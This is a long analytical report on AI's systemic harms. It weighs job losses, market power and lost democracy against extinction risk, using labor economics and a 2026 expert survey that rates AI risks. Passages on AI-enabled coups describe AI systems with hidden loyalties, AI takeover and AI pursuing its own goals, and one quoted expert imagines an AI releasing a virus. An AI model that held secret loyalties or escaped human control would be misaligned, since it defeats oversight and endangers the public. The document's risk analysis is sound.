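### What has happened to employment

AI has had little visible effect on total employment so far. Carbonaro (2026) reports in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* that US unemployment fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026, although the economy lost 6,000 jobs that month. The unemployment rate makes the labor market look healthier than it is, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labor force shrank by 1 million over the year. But an aging population and lower immigration would shrink it with or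 without AI.

The clearest warning sign is in young people's employment. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no economy-wide displacement in payroll records up to June 2026. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with other occupations, compared with a gap of 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more. About half of the gap comes from growth in the comparison group, since young people's employment fell by 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by 10% in the rest.

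Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites research in which the effect weakens considerably after accounting for remote work, and other studies that found no distinct fall in junior hiring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and total employment.

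Employers' announcements provide a rough count of jobs lost to AI. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, reports that US employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November. The Chinese financial news site 中财网, in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), adds from the same survey that employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts between January and November, 21% of the total. Some of those cuts may never happen, and companies may blame AI rather than admit that sales are poor. But the count also omits jobs that employers leave unfilled without announcing it. At this pace, employers would attribute about 1.55 million cuts to AI over ten years.

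*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), by two researchers at the AI company micro1, presents a model that gives a low and a high projection for the fall in paid hours. In the model, AI lets firms make their existing products with fewer paid hours. Hours fall first and recover later because firms need time to expand and entrepreneurs need time to bring new products to market. If the whole efficiency gain arrives at once, paid hours fall by 4.6%. If the same gain spreads over seven years, which Esposito and Zhang consider closer to actual adoption, hours dip by about a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years.

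About 166 million Americans have jobs. If all the lost hours came from lost jobs, the low projection would mean about 410,000 displaced workers and the high one 7.6 million. Both are net figures, so they exclude anyone who loses a job while another firm hires someone else. The model also assumes that people still check AI's work and maintain each product. It can't represent an economy in which AI needs hardly any human help, so 7.6 million is not an upper limit.

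### What a displaced worker loses

The standard estimate of lost earnings comes from Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, who used US Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. They studied men aged 50 or younger who had worked for the same firm for at least three years. The firm had at least 50 employees, and the men lost their jobs when it cut its workforce by 30% or more. The method has three steps:

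1. Follow each man's yearly earnings for up to 20 years after the layoff.
2. Estimate what he would have earned otherwise from similar men who kept their jobs, allowing for age and earlier pay.
3. Add up the yearly shortfalls, discounting later years at 5%.

If d₁ is the shortfall in the first year, d₂ in the second and so on, the loss is

d₁ + d₂ / 1.05 + d₃ / 1.05² + … + d₂₀ / 1.05¹⁹.

Men laid off outside recessions at first earn about 25% less than the comparison group, and ten to twenty years later they still earn about 10% less. The shortfalls after year ten are extrapolations, because many of the men lost their jobs too recently for 20 years of data. Across all years, the average loss is $77,557 in 2000 dollars, or 1.71 years of previous pay. Consumer prices have nearly doubled since 2000, so this is about $150,000 today.

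That is probably too high for a typical worker. Women in the same data lost $38,033, so a group with equal numbers of men and women would lose around $113,000 each in today's money. The state of the labor market matters even more. Men who lost their jobs when unemployment was below 5% lost about a year's pay, or $100,000 today, while those who lost them when it was 8% or more lost 2.8 years' pay, or $240,000. Including people who left their firms for other reasons in the comparison group would cut the estimates by about a quarter, and dropping the 5% discount would raise them by perhaps a third to a half.

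The sample also fits the current evidence on AI poorly. Davis and von Wachter studied established employees who lost good jobs, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people were not being hired in the first place, so applying the $150,000 figure to a graduate who takes a worse first job is a guess.

Losing a job can also shorten a worker's life. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) matched employment records from Pennsylvania with death records. They followed men who had kept the same main employer from 1974 to 1979 and then left it between 1980 and 1986, around the time the firm shrank by at least 30%. These men's death rate was 50% to 100% higher than expected in the year after the job loss, and still 10% to 15% higher twenty years later. If that increase lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would die 1.0 to 1.5 years earlier on average.

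The last step is easy to check. Adult death rates roughly double with every eight years of age, so a permanent increase of 10% to 15% gives a man the death rate of someone 1.1 to 1.6 years older. He should lose slightly less life expectancy than that, which agrees with the published range.

It is less certain that the result applies to other workers. Pennsylvania had a severe recession in the early 1980s, and Sullivan and von Wachter accept that their estimate may overstate the average effect. Davis and von Wachter call it "a very bad case scenario", though they thought it might fit the years after 2008. The effect was small for men who lost their jobs near retirement. Among the European studies that Sullivan and von Wachter cite, one found extra deaths in Sweden for up to four years and another found none in Finland. It is therefore generous to assume that every displaced worker loses 1.25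 years of life, the middle of the range.

### Caps for four cases

Suppose AI displaces 10 million US workers over ten years and each loses $150,000 in earnings. The systemic loss is then $1.5 trillion. Dividing that loss by the US valuation of $3.4 quadrillion gives a cap on the extinction probability of about 1 in 2,300.

Now add the lost years of life. At $250,000 a year, slightly more than the $246,000 that follows from a VSL of $10 million, 1.25 years are worth $312,500. Each worker's total loss rises to $462,500, so

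cap = 10 million × $462,500 / $3.4 quadrillion ≈ 1 in 740, or 0.14%.

The table applies the same losses per worker to the other cases.

| Case | Workers displaced | Cap, earnings only | Loss including life-years | Cap including life-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low projection | 410,000 | 1 in 55,000 | $190 billion | 1 in 18,000 |
| Announced AI cuts at the 2026 pace | 1.55 million | 1 in 15,000 | $720 billion | 1 in 4,700 |
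| High projection | 7.6 million | 1 in 3,000 | $3.5 trillion | 1 in 970 |
| Assumed case | 10 million | 1 in 2,300 | $4.6 trillion | 1 in 740 |

The assumed case is severe. For comparison, 6.9 million Americans with at least three years in their jobs were laid off from 2007 to 2009, which included the worst of the financial crisis, and many of them would have lost their jobs even without the crisis. The cap would rise to 1% only if AI displaced about 74 million workers, more than two in five of those now employed.

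About two thirds of the loss in the last two columns comes from earlier deaths, which is the less certain part. Some of the harm from these deaths may also be counted twice. Sullivan and von Wachter calculate that lower pay can explain 50% to 75% of the long-run rise in death rates, and if workers value money partly for the health it buys, the earnings figure already includes some of this harm. Counting only a quarter of the lost life-years would reduce the cap in the assumed case to about 1 in 1,500. But people probably don't fully allow for their health when they judge how bad a pay cut would be.

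The totals leave out other damage. Davis and von Wachter cite research in which children did worse at school after a parent lost a job, and sons whose fathers' earnings fell went on to earn less themselves. They also show that workers' fear of losing their jobs rises when the labor market weakens. If avoiding that fear were worth $1,000 to each of the 166 million people with jobs, including it would add $166 billion, less than 4% of the total in the assumed case.

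### Who gains what workers lose

The calculation so far counts every dollar a worker loses as a loss to the country. Suppose a firm replaces an employee who earns $80,000 with software that costs $20,000. The worker loses $80,000, but $60,000 of it goes to the firm's owners as profit or to its customers through lower prices. The country hasn't lost that $60,000, because it has moved from the worker to other people. It is also separate from the new benefits that the comparison leaves out.

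If half of the $1.5 trillion in lost earnings goes to other people, the total loss in the assumed case falls to $3.9 trillion and the cap falls to 1 in 880. If all of it does, only the lost life-years remain, and the cap is about 1 in 1,100.

However, a dollar usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists often assume that its value is inversely proportional to income raised to the power θ, which also sets risk aversion in Growiec and Prettner's model. For someone on half the average income, a dollar counts double at θ = 1 and 2.8 times at θ = 1.5. This weighting is also consistent with the US valuation, which counts rich and poor lives equally. Doubling the weight of lost earnings, without subtracting anyone's gains, raises the cap to 1 in 560.

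The two adjustments can be combined:

net loss per dollar = worker's weight − share that others gain × their weight.

Suppose that workers on half the average income lose the money, people on twice the average gain all of it, and θ is 1. Each dollar transferred then counts as a $2 loss to the workers and a $0.50 gain to the recipients. The net loss is $1.50 per dollar, and the cap is about 1 in 630. A pure transfer from poor to rich can therefore cause a loss larger than the amount transferred, even without counting any political power the owners gain.

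But AI may not mainly displace the poor. The men in Davis and von Wachter's sample had earned about $88,000 a year in today's money, and many of the jobs most exposed to AI are office jobs. For well-paid workers the weight could be 1 or less, and subtracting other people's gains would then have the larger effect. In these examples the cap in the assumed case ranges from 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 560, a factor of two, whereas the low and high projections differ by a factor of 18.

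### Slow diffusion and the size of the harm

Narayanan and Kapoor list massive job losses in specific occupations among the systemic harms, but they also expect AI to change work slowly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they argue that companies need time to build products around a new capability and that organizations and laws change slowly. They therefore think rapid and widespread displacement, such as the "white-collar bloodbath" they attribute to Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, is unlikely.

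If they are right, fewer people lose their jobs and the cap is lower. In Esposito and Zhang's model, spreading the same gain over seven years lowers the cap from 1 in 970 to 1 in 18,000. The earnings loss per displaced worker should fall too, because when layoffs are spread out, people can look for work in a healthier market. The sudden shock would push unemployment above 8%, where each displaced worker loses about $240,000. In the gradual case, unemployment would stay below 5%, where the loss is about $100,000. With those figures, the cap is about 1 in 810 for the sudden shock and 1 in 20,000 for the gradual case, a factor of 25 apart.

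If job losses are the only systemic harm counted, slow diffusion supports the ranking only if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than it reduces the losses to workers. It might do so for an AI takeover, since people would have more time to notice failures and correct them. It helps much less against deliberate misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor note in the same essay that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI, and for this risk they rely on better defenses, such as screening orders for synthetic biology. Suppose the chance of extinction through misuse is 1 in 5,000 however fast businesses adopt AI. The ranking then holds if job losses are sudden but not if they are gradual.

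A defender of the ranking can reply that slow harms can still be large. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) describes the normal pattern of new technology as "short-run pain and long-run growth", but the pain can last for much of a working life. Esposito and Zhang themselves warn that adjustment can take a generation. Slow change across the economy can also hide rapid decline in one occupation. If AI displaced 3 million people in a single occupation over the decade, at the same loss per worker, the cap would be about 1 in 2,500.

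AI could also hold down the pay of people who keep their jobs. If it lowered everyone's pay by 1%, workers earning $70,000 on average would each lose $700 a year, or about $1.2 trillion together over ten years. Even without layoffs, the cap from this loss alone would be about 1 in 2,900. So far, Brynjolfsson and colleagues see the effects mainly in employment, not base pay. Much of the money workers lost would also go to employers and customers.

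The ten-year horizon may also leave out most of a slow harm. If AI displaced a million workers a year for thirty years, the loss would be $13.9 trillion and the cap would be about 1 in 245. But this cap applies to the chance of extinction over thirty years, which would also be higher than over ten. If both dangers continue at a steady yearly rate, a longer horizon doesn't change the comparison. A longer horizon favors the ranking only if job losses grow faster over time than the risk of extinction does, and more capable AI could well increase both.

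## Concentrated economic and political power against extinction

Concentrated power could harm almost everyone in a country for decades, while even the severe job-loss case, with 10 million displaced workers, directly affects only about 3% of Americans. Concentrated power therefore gives the highest caps on the probability of extinction of all the harms considered here.

Economic and political power need separate estimates. Firms with market power can charge their customers more, while a small group with political power can stop people from choosing or removing their government. One can lead to the other. An expert survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives the example of three AI corporations that amass data and sell it to a government, which uses it for surveillance.

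### What market power costs

A markup is the ratio of a product's price to the cost of making one more unit. At a markup of 1.15, a firm charges $115 for something that costs $100 to make. A customer who would pay up to $110 goes without, although a price of $105 would have left both sides better off. The economy loses the value of these missed sales, while the extra $15 from each customer who does buy is only a transfer to the firm's owners. When most firms charge markups, the markups act like a tax on everything those firms produce, and people work, invest and consume less.

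In *How Costly Are Markups?* (2018), Edmond, Midrigan and Xu estimated the loss with a model of the US economy. At an average markup of 1.15, removing the distortions would be worth as much to a typical consumer as a 6.6% rise in consumption. About three quarters of the loss comes from the tax-like effect. Most of the rest arises because large firms charge higher markups than small ones and so produce too little relative to them. At an average markup of 1.25 the loss is 18.9%, which Edmond and colleagues treat as an upper bound. Consumers own the firms in this model, so both figures already account for the profits they receive.

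Suppose AI strengthens market power enough to cut everyone's consumption by 5% for 40 years, roughly the time a 40-year-old American has left. Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, so

5% × $56,000 × 40 = $112,000 a person,

and dividing by $10 million gives a cap of about 1.1%. For the whole country the loss is $38 trillion, about eight times the loss from displacing 10 million workers.

This calculation counts a dollar lost in 40 years as much as a dollar lost today. But a VSL is what people would pay now, which presumably reflects the lower weight they put on distant years. Discounting the lost consumption at 3% a year reduces it to about $65,000 a person and the cap to 0.65%. If AI cut consumption by 5% in every country, the undiscounted cap would still be about 1.1% on the income-adjusted world valuation. On the equal world valuation it would be only about 0.2%, because people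 in poorer countries have less consumption to lose.

Weak competition can cost customers much more than it costs the economy as a whole. In *Product Differentiation and Oligopoly*, Pellegrino (2023) estimated that weak competition among US public corporations in 2019 lowered the combined gains of customers and owners by 11.5%, and customers' gains alone by 31%. In dollars, customers lost nearly three times as much as the economy, and the difference went to owners as profit. If the same ratio applied to the assumed case and owners' profits counted for nothing, the cap would be about 3%. That weighting is extreme, since many customers also own shares through their pensions.

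Even a 5% welfare loss is a lot to attribute to AI. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Mongey (2021) found in *Quantifying Market Power and Business Dynamism in the Macroeconomy* that changes in technology and market structure lowered US welfare by 9% between 1980 and 2016, or about 2.5% a decade. Interpolating between Edmond and colleagues' two results suggests that a 5% loss would require the average markup to rise from 1.15 to about 1.20.

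It is unclear whether AI will raise markups. The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) found no significant link between firms' use of non-generative AI and their market power, but it found that markups grew faster where firms patented more AI, particularly in information technology. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) predicts that further adoption will probably make industries less concentrated, because smaller firms will start using AI too.

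In the model that Jackson and Kanik (2026) present in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, a monopoly in the supply of AI mostly reduces a benefit. The monopolist charges more for AI, so firms adopt less of it and output is lower than under competition, but the economy still gains from AI. The comparison with extinction leaves benefits out, so most of this effect doesn't count as a systemic loss. The monopolist also displaces fewer workers than competing suppliers would. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, identify a harm that does belong in the systemic loss. Under some conditions, cheap AI first cuts displaced workers' real wages, and a later rise in its price harms them again. Because that harm falls on displaced workers, it can't justify assuming a 5% loss for everyone.

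### What people lose without democracy

Losing democracy can reduce people's incomes, and this is the easiest of its harms to estimate. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and found that 25 years after becoming a democracy, a country has about 20% higher GDP per head than it would have had otherwise. GDP usually dips just before a country democratizes, so a simple before-and-after comparison would count some of the recovery as an effect of democracy. They therefore adjusted for each country's recent GDP, and two other methods gave similar results.

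If losing democracy reverses this gain, income ends up about 17% lower. If the gap opens evenly over 25 years and then lasts another 15, each person loses about 4.6 years' worth of consumption. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years' consumption, so the loss is 2.6% of the value of a life. This is a rough guide to what a rich country would lose, since the 20% figure comes from countries that gained democracy, many of them poor.

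The number of deaths varies far more. The junta that seized power in Argentina in 1976 killed somewhere between 9,000 and 30,000 people, or at most about 0.1% of the population. The Khmer Rouge, who took over a country that was already not a democracy, caused the deaths of roughly a fifth of all Cambodians in under four years. Most dictatorships are much closer to Argentina's than to Cambodia's, but the worst ones greatly raise the expected number of deaths.

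Survey experiments can give a rough price for liberty, which has no market price. In *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes* (2023), Adserà, Arenas and Boix asked 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States to compare pairs of imaginary societies. The societies differed at random in features such as free elections, public health insurance and the respondent's own income. Adserà and colleagues used the ratings to calculate how much extra income would make up for losing free elections. For Americans, the amount was $13,165 a month, enough to more than triple the average monthly income of $6,000.

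That comes to $158,000 a year. A year of life is worth about $246,000 at the usual VSL, so free elections would account for 64% of the value of an American's life. Taken literally, this means the average American would accept nearly a two-in-three risk of immediate death to avoid living without elections, which is hard to believe. The highest income in the experiment was only 1.25 times the average, so the figure for a tripled income is an extrapolation. Respondents also didn't have to give anything up when they answered.

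People in other countries value elections differently. *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2026) reports a similar experiment in eight countries. Americans would give up free elections for a raise of two to three times the country's average income, while respondents in urban China would accept a quarter to a third of China's average income. If a year of life is worth the same multiple of income in both countries, a quarter of average income is about 7% of the value of a life. People who have never had free elections may undervalue them, or Americans may overrate how much elections affect their lives.

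### How AI could help a small group take power

Even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can refuse to carry out orders. AI could weaken this check by doing their work. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, from a research group that studies advanced AI, considers systems that surpass top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. It identifies three dangers:

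- Leaders could build an AI workforce that is loyal to them alone.
- AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect.
- A few people could gain exclusive access to the capabilities that a coup requires.

Forethought thinks a coup could happen even in an established democracy, and that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects.

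How long the group stays in power matters as much as whether it takes power. Argentina's junta, for example, fell after seven years. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests whether language models help users who want to shift power, cites Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme concentration, which includes entrenching power as well as acquiring it and disempowering others. It also cites MacAskill and Assadi on how people with political power can lock it in by shaping the institutions that preserve it. AI that replaces soldiers and officials could also help a regime last, because fewer people would be in a position to turn against it.

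Less advanced AI could also support authoritarian rule through surveillance and persuasion. But as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, concentrated power does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts that outcome also has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. Courts, elections and rival companies would all have to be too weak, for example. (Narayanan and Kapoor worry that safety policies could contribute by restricting powerful AI to a few organizations.)

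### The cap for lost self-government

Let s be the probability that AI causes such an outcome within ten years, and f the fraction of the value of a life that the outcome destroys. The expected loss per person is s × f × VSL. Dividing by the VSL gives

cap = s × f.

The price of a life cancels out, as it does when we compare deaths with deaths. If we assume that s is 10% and f is 30%, the cap is 3%. An f of 30% is between the Chinese and American valuations of free elections and far more than the 2.6% from lost income. It would be too high for a dictatorship that leaves most people's daily lives alone, and possibly too low for one that kills on a large scale.

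If the regime falls while people still have years to live, f is smaller. With 40 years of life left,

f = fraction of each year's value lost × years under the regime / 40.

The table varies the probability, the severity and the duration.

| Case | Probability (s) | Value lost each year | Years | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed case | 10% | 30% | 40 | 3% |
| Less likely | 1% | 30% | 40 | 0.3% |
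| Milder | 10% | 10% | 40 | 1% |
| As short as Argentina's junta | 10% | 30% | 7 | 0.5% |
| Less likely, milder and shorter | 1% | 10% | 7 | 1 in 5,700 |
| Likelier and harsher | 30% | 60% | 40 | 18% |

The cap ranges from 1 in 5,700 to 18%, a factor of about 1,000, and there is little evidence to narrow that range. Nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled coup, so any figure for s is a personal judgment, just as estimates of extinction are. Acemoglu and colleagues count 71 reversals from democracy to nondemocracy between 1960 and 2010, but s should include only breakdowns that would not have happened without AI.

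The assumed case gives a higher cap than discrimination or job losses mainly because it affects everyone for the rest of their lives. Its expected loss is $300,000 per person, compared with about $13,600 per American from displacing 10 million workers and $122 per person from the assumed worldwide losses from discrimination. If the regime harmed only 3% of the population and left everyone else as well off as before, the cap would fall from 3% to 0.09%.

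The cap also depends on whose losses are counted. For a coup confined to the United States, the cap is 3% if both losses cover only Americans, but about 0.12% if the coup is compared with the deaths of everyone alive. For a worldwide cap of 3%, s would have to be the chance that people almost everywhere lose self-government, which is surely lower than the chance of a coup in one country.

### Whether the high caps support the ranking

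Someone who accepts the 3% cap can put the chance of extinction at 1% or 2% and still rank concentrated power first. However, concentrated power may then be an existential risk itself. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) adopts the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which covers both human extinction and an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. A permanent worldwide dictatorship could well meet this definition even if nobody died. Ranking it above extinction would then mean ranking one existential risk above another, which is no reason to worry less about existential risk as a whole.

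Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that their systemic harms are existential, could still accept the assumed case, because humanity could recover from a regime that lasts 40 years. Permanence would add nothing to the cap anyway as long as only people now alive count. What they would need is a 10% chance that AI brings about a regime of this length. Suppose instead that the chance of any breakdown is 10%, but that only one breakdown in twenty lasts a lifetime and the rest last seven years. At 30% of each year's value, the cap is

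0.5% × 30% + 9.5% × 5.25% ≈ 0.65%.

Forethought's scenario is also hard to use to justify a high value of s, because it requires AI that outperforms the best human experts in several dangerous fields. Narayanan and Kapoor's ranking is conditional on AI being normal technology, and in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay they call superintelligent AI, as usually conceived, incoherent. A defender of the ranking can't assume extremely capable AI when estimating the risk of a coup and normal AI when estimating the risk of extinction.

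Suppose such AI arrives with probability q and then has a 10% chance of enabling a lasting takeover by a small group. With f at 30%, the cap on the probability of extinction is q × 3%. If extinction also requires such AI, its probability is q multiplied by the chance of extinction once the AI exists. The q cancels, so the ranking holds only if that chance is below 3%. Making the AI less likely lowers both risks by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

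A better defense of the ranking is that a coup requires AI that obeys the people staging it, whereas an AI takeover requires AI that nobody can control. Progress in controlling AI could therefore make extinction less likely while leaving the risk of a coup unchanged or raising it. Someone who expects engineers to solve the control problem but doesn't trust the people who will give the orders could reasonably put the conditional chance of extinction below 3%.

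Concentrated power might also contribute to extinction gradually. Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive AI takeover with an accumulative hypothesis, in which harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption reinforce one another until a shock that society could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

If this is right, part of the extinction risk belongs on the side of the systemic harms. Let a be the probability of extinction through accumulated harms and d the probability of extinction through a decisive event. With S as the systemic loss short of extinction and E as the extinction loss, systemic harms rank first when

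S + a × E > d × E, or d − a < S / E.

The cap then applies to the difference between the two probabilities, *d* − *a*. If the cap is 3% and *a* is 1%, *d* could be as high as 4%, for a total extinction risk of nearly 5%. If *a* is larger than *d*, systemic harms rank first however little other damage they do.

But the accumulative hypothesis describes a collapse that some people might survive, so only collapses that lead to extinction count towards a. If one collapse in ten led to extinction, a 1% chance of collapse would raise the limit on d by 0.1 percentage points. The other nine in ten would still add to S, since a collapse can kill billions. If each of those killed half the population, they would add another 0.45 points. Narayanan and Kapoor can claim little of either addition as long as they hold that systemic harms are unlikely to be existential.

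## A survey that rates all AI risks on one severity scale

The 10% chance of a lasting takeover in the previous section was an assumption. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, reports experts' estimates of the chances. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 specialists in AI risk to rate 24 risks on the same five-point scale. The risks range from discrimination to AI that pursues its own goals, so the ratings look like a direct test of the ranking.

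### How the survey worked

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times without meeting. Before each round after the first, members see how the others answered and why, but not who gave which answer, and can then revise their own answers. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague. Sharing reasons helps remove disagreements that arise only because people read a question differently. This panel had three rounds, from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them.

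The experts estimated the harm from each risk over the five years to late 2030 in two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and companies add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they take cost-effective measures, which the researchers deliberately left vague.

For each risk, an expert spread 100 points over five levels of severity. Putting 20 points on a level meant giving it a 20% chance. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below.

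| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | None, but severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
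| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million, or an existential threat to humanity | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the survey, told experts to use the highest severity level that applied when a risk could do several kinds of harm. A loss of $100 billion therefore counts as catastrophic even if nobody dies.

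### How the systemic risks ranked

The table gives the results for five of the risks. Mean severity is for business as usual.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | At most 3.44 | About 17% | 9% |
| Inequality and unemployment | At most 3.44 | 11% to 19% | 11% |
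| Discrimination | At most 3.44 | 5% to 18% | 5% to 10% |

The limits and ranges in the last three rows follow from results for the 24 risks as a group. For example, the five risks with the highest mean severity all scored 3.44 or more, and the three risks in these rows were not among them.

Power centralization came fourth, 0.02 points behind three risks that tied for first: dangerous capabilities, competition between AI developers, and weapons and cyberattacks. False information was fifth. These gaps are tiny compared with the uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the chance of catastrophe runs from 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralization and from 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities. When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, slightly more chose power centralization (23.5%) than dangerous capabilities (21.6%).

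Systemic risks rank even higher once mitigations are in place. Only five risks then still have more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, and three of them are power centralization, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The chance for AI pursuing its own goals drops to 9%, just below inequality. A defender of Narayanan and Kapoor's ranking could fairly cite this, since it suggests experts think that, after some sensible precautions, inequality and job losses are at least as likely to be catastrophic as misaligned AI.

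The survey is good evidence that specialists take systemic harms seriously, and equally good evidence that they take dangerous AI seriously. Its main practical conclusion applies to both. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey, argues that most risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable and require safeguards. Deciding whether a risk meets that standard requires knowing only that it could reach the catastrophic level, but ranking one catastrophe above another also requires knowing how far each would exceed that level.

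### A top level with no ceiling

Level 5 includes both an event that kills 1 million people and one that kills all 8.2 billion, a death toll 8,200 times higher. The experts' written comments show how wide the level is. One expert pointed out that a year of unemployment for 1 million software engineers earning $100,000 each would count as catastrophic, even if society as a whole was flourishing. Another imagined an AI system with access to a laboratory creating a virus that "leaks and kills humanity".

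Ordinary harms can reach level 5 because losses add up over the five years. In comments on scams and cyberattacks, experts put the threshold at $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. Job losses could also reach level 5. If US employers kept blaming AI for job cuts at the 2026 pace, about 775,000 workers would lose their jobs in five years. At $150,000 each, their lost earnings would be about $116 billion. That counts as a catastrophe on the survey's scale, but on the US valuation it would outrank extinction only if the five-year chance of extinction were below about 1 in 29,000.

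Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the experts saw a 20% chance of AI acquiring dangerous weapons capabilities or doing mass harm "that could kill millions". News coverage like this can hide the fact that a purely financial loss would also have justified the experts' ratings, though many of them may well have had deaths on that scale in mind.

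Mean severity is even less suited to comparing expected losses. According to MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, it is the average of the level numbers, weighted by probability. Moving from negligible to minor therefore adds as much as moving from severe to catastrophic. Suppose one risk is certain to kill 99 people, while another has a 40% chance of killing everyone and otherwise does no harm. The first risk scores 3, and the second scores

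0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6.

The risk with 3.3 billion expected deaths ranks below the one with 99.

The chance of catastrophe is more useful, because multiplying it by the size of the catastrophe gives an expected loss. The size has to come from another source, though. The table shows the cap that a 10% rating puts on the probability of extinction within the same five years, for three catastrophe sizes under the equal world valuation.

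| What the 10% chance refers to | Expected loss | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| A loss of $100 billion | $10 billion | 1 in 8.2 million |
| 1 million deaths | 100,000 deaths | 1 in 82,000 |
| Lock-in as bad as 100 million deaths | As bad as 10 million deaths | 1 in 820 |

The last row comes from a note in the study, where the researchers concede that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. A worldwide regime that destroyed 30% of the value of everyone's life, as in the previous section's assumed case, would be even worse. It would be as bad as about 2.5 billion deaths, and the cap would be 3%. The same 10% rating can therefore lead to caps that differ by a factor of about 250,000.

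The extinction side of the comparison has the same gap. Experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, but the survey did not ask what share of those catastrophes would be extinctions. If every catastrophe from power centralization is as bad as 1 million deaths, its 18% rating implies an expected loss equal to 180,000 deaths. Extinction alone would match this if it accounted for 1 in 9,800 of the catastrophes from dangerous capabilities. If each power centralization catastrophe is instead as bad as 100 million deaths, extinction would have to account for 1 in 98. Two people could agree with every number in the survey and still rank the two risks in opposite orders if they disagree about this share.

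### A death for $100,000

The scale also lists deaths alongside financial losses. If 1 million deaths and a loss of $100 billion are equally bad, a death is worth $100,000, a hundredth of the $10 million this report uses for the United States. Extinction would then cost $820 trillion instead of $82 quadrillion, and the cap for any given financial loss would be 100 times as high. For a worldwide loss of $1 trillion, it would rise from 1 in 82,000 to 1 in 820.

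Nobody involved in the survey recommends this price, and the scale doesn't apply it consistently. Level 3 begins at one death or $1 million, which suggests a price ten times as high. The $100,000 figure is also partly accidental. The researchers first set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion, which would have implied $10,000 a death. They raised it after six experts tested the survey. Their reason, that some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, was sensible but unrelated to the value of a life.

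Moving it also left a gap between $10 billion, where severe losses end, and $100 billion, where catastrophic ones begin. One expert asked which level to choose for a loss in between. The Dutch compensation bill, at about $14 billion, would fall in this gap if an expert judged the scandal only by its cost.

An expert who treated the two thresholds as equivalent would give financial losses far too much weight relative to deaths. Even the income-adjusted world valuation of $1.65 million per life is more than 16 times the value the thresholds imply. Risks such as unemployment, which do much of their damage through lost income, would therefore be rated too severe. The scale may underrate lost self-government, since it puts a permanent worldwide dictatorship at the same level as 1 million deaths.

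The researchers acknowledge that the severity thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent. They add that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss, and may have imagined different ways of reaching the same severity level. They suspect that security threats are easier to picture at each level than gradual social change, which could have lowered the ratings of some systemic harms.

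### How far to trust the probabilities

The researchers say the percentages are averages of subjective judgments and summarize "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They warn that slightly different thresholds could push some risks above or below 10%.

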